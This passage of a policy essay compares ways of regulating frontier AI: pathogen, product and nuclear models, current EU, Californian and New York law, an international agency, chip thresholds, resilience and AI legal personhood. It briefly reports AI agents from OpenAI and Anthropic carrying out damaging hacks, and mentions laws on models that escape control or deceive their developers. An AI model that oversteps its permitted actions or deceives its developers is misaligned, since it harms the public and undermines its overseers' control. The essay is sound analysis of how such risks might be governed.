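The government currently lists more than 60 dangerous organisms and toxins. A laboratory must register before possessing any of them, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. The laboratory must report a theft, loss or release immediately. It also needs advance approval for certain experiments, such as making a listed organism resistant to the drugs doctors use against it. These rules add to the biosafety levels and the new limits on federal funding.

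The pathogen approach applies earlier than the other two, at the stage when OpenAI's agents did their damage. At that stage there may be no product on sale, and nobody has yet applied to operate anything. A regulator could require approval for listed kinds of training runs or tests, such as letting thousands of agents practise attacking software. Writing the list would be difficult because nobody can test an AI model's abilities before training it. Regulators would have to list things they can see beforehand, such as the amount of computing or the type of test.

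Victims fare worst under the pathogen model. After foot-and-mouth disease leaked from Pirbright in 2007, British taxpayers compensated farmers for slaughtered animals. Farmers with healthy herds sued because restrictions had stopped them from moving or selling livestock. In 2009, the High Court in London dismissed their claims for purely financial loss. An AI agent that shut down a payment system might likewise leave many people with financial losses they could not recover.

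### Which model do AI rules follow?

Current AI laws are closest to product safety law, and much of what they require is disclosure. None of the main rules in the table requires developers to carry insurance or to get a government licence before training or release.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the weights |
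| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026, voluntary | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee |

The EU's rules for AI come nearest to nuclear regulation. Its code of practice names loss of control as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and weapons of mass destruction. A company that signs the code has to decide in advance what level of each risk is acceptable. Around the time it releases a model, it has to send the EU's AI Office a report on the model that explains why it considers the risk acceptable. This resembles a safety case, but the company doesn't need the office's approval to release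 the model. The Commission can later demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this works only while the company controls the copies.

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must still meet their duties under the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the part on safety and security. The rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring or medical devices, follow product law much more closely and require checks and a safety mark before sale. The EU has delayed these rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

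The Act doesn't specify who must compensate victims. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) describes this as a move from liability towards compliance in advance. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament wanted the directive back, while the centre-right said the existing rules were enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the new law to cover testing and development as well. After the events of July, that is the most useful part of the proposal, because the product directive covers only products that someone has sold or put into service. The Commission is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' hacks.

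California comes closer than most places to treating loss of control as a legal category. Developers there must report incidents in which they lose control of a model and someone dies or is injured, and incidents in which a model deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also assess the danger from models they use only internally. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for companies this size. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from starting to train a model until they could shut it down completely.

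In New York, developers have to register from November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*. Illinois has instead regulated a particular use, prohibiting companies since August 2025 from offering therapy by AI and reserving that work for licensed people. A bill introduced there in 2026 proposed to protect frontier developers from liability for very large harms if they published safety reports and did not cause the harms intentionally or recklessly. Such a rule would reduce the company's expected loss in the earlier example from $20 million to almost nothing, without replacing liability with a licence or an insurance pool.

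The White House accord resembles none of the three models, because nobody can enforce it. Trump said top tech firms had signed it to "self-police" AI development, according to the Associated Press. An outside auditor could still find weaknesses a company had missed. But a company that breaks its promise faces only embarrassment, and it can drop the promise when a competitor gets ahead, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

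Some American politicians want to go further. The day after the accord, senators from both parties pushed for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Altman has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc. However, an executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so even the modest rules in California and New York may not last.

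### An international agency for AI

The best argument for an international agency is that a national licence does little if a company can train the same model abroad. In 2023, Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed a body like the IAEA for projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits and limit how companies deploy them. The UN Secretary-General backed the idea of an international agency the same year.

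The IAEA's inspectors check that countries do not secretly turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. A country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors then weigh and measure samples, seal containers, install cameras and look for discrepancies. They assume a country could make a bomb with roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium. If a country won't explain a discrepancy, the agency can report the country to the UN Security Council.

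Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people expected. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or more countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. Inspections helped keep the number down, but so did alliances and high costs. Inspections have also failed at times. Iraq ran a secret programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

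The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a poor model for preventing accidents. Its inspectors have legal powers to look for diverted nuclear material, but its reactor safety standards are mostly advice. It could not have ordered the Soviet Union to build a containment building at Chernobyl. An AI agency with the same powers would therefore be better at detecting a secret project or stolen chips than at stopping a badly run test at a company that had declared all its work. To stop such a test, it would need the powers of a national regulator like the one that licenses American reactors. Governments have never given an international body those powers over nuclear energy.

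Bryson is more sympathetic to the nuclear comparison. She and David Backovsky discussed it in *Going Nuclear?*, a 2023 article about precedents for governing AI across borders. Her earlier point that good uses don't cancel out bad ones doesn't depend on the properties of uranium. But the dangers she had in mind include technology companies gaining influence over their regulators and the suppression of political opposition. An agency that counted chips would detect neither, since the government using the chips might well have declared them. Her argument therefore supports international rules for AI, but not necessarily an inspectorate like the IAEA.

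### Uranium, chips and resilience

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium, which made limits on nuclear weapons enforceable. The main techniques for building AI are public, and they think rivals can match the best models within months. Even with the uranium bottleneck, limiting nuclear weapons took a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force.

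They expect attempts to control the spread of AI to become steadily more intrusive. A government that wanted to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would have to restrict openly published models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. It would also have to start again with each new digital technology. They point to the 1990s, when the US government tried to restrict encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. The government eventually gave up, and encryption now protects online banking.

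Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put the effort into resilience. When worms began spreading across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and repaired software faster. Governments did not ration computers. Programs that find flaws much faster than any person have been free for years, and they have helped defenders more than attackers. Against biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

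One reply is that AI does have a bottleneck in advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the leading AI chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that chips are also easy to detect and count when a company uses many of them together.

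The amounts involved make this plausible. California's law applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, so reaching that threshold takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. To finish in 90 days, a company needs about 32,000 chips and enough electricity for a small town, and an inspector could find an operation that large.

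But the number of chips needed falls over time. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, the same ability would need 4,000 chips after two years and 500 after four, even if the chips themselves did not improve. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has not shrunk like that. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it.

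Chips are therefore a temporary bottleneck. Inspectors can use them to identify who is training the most capable models this year, but controlling chips can't keep criminals from getting the abilities those models had last year. Kapoor and Narayanan are right about misuse, the subject of their essay. They accept that even a few months' delay could help defenders prepare, and they regard American export controls on chips as a modest measure.

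If the aim is to prevent loss of control during training, it doesn't matter much that other developers will catch up in a few months, because the purpose of regulation is to make sure that whoever is ahead takes precautions. Only a few companies at a time can afford the largest training runs. Inspecting those runs would be far less intrusive than policing every copy of every model, and it would not require banning open publication.

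As the liability example shows, resilience can also give developers less reason to be careful, because they save money when hospitals, schools and power companies pay to protect themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan regard it as an advantage that resilience puts no costs on AI companies, but those companies should probably bear some of the costs. They call resilience far less burdensome than controlling the spread of AI, but don't estimate what either would cost. They also admit that it requires many agencies and industries to cooperate, which the American government is bad at. Resilience is still worth investing in, since a hospital with good backups will recover better from any attack, and it could pay for itself even if the largest developers also needed licences.

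### Should a robot be its own legal person?

If an AI system keeps learning after its sale, it may be hard to decide which of several companies caused the harm. In a February 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for damage they caused. The resolution also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

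An AI would not have to be conscious to be a legal person. A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in law, such as owning property or being a party to a lawsuit. Companies are legal persons, and so are some Hindu deities in India and a river in New Zealand. Supporters could argue that an electronic person with its own insurance would give victims one obvious party to sue.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected in *Of, for, and by the people*, also published in 2017. They agreed that legislators could make a robot a legal person but questioned whether this would help anybody. A robot has no money unless someone gives it some, and a court can't make it regret anything. Its owner could therefore avoid liability by making the robot liable instead and leaving it with no money to pay. They compared this with the International Tin Council, an intergovernmental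 organisation that tried to keep up the price of tin. It collapsed in 1985 with debts of hundreds of millions of pounds, and British judges ruled that its member states did not have to pay them because the council was a separate legal person.

If a robot with $1 million of its own had the same 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing $100 billion of harm as in the liability example, its expected loss would be only $1,000 a year. The people who could make it safer might have nothing at stake. Legislators could require the robot to carry more insurance, but the protection would then come from the insurance, and they could require the owner to carry the same insurance. Most countries require cars to be insured without treating them as legal persons.

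The European Parliament changed its position in 2020 and said that AI systems should not have legal personality. Several American states have put this into law. Idaho ruled out personhood for AI, animals and features of the environment in 2022, and North Dakota and Utah passed similar laws in the next two years. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property or managing a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that some American company laws make this kind of management possible, because a founder could put software in charge of a company and then leave, so that it had no human members.

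Even where the law denies a machine personhood, a company can try to blame it for harm. A separate California law, in effect since January 2026, prevents defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This gives legal force to a central idea of the British Principles of Robotics, that responsibility lies with people, not robots. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was more to blame. An injured person may therefore face one company that trained the model, another that built the agent and a third that gave it the passwords, each blaming the others. Under the EU directive, every manufacturer liable for the same damage owes the victim the full amount, and the companies settle their shares among themselves afterwards.
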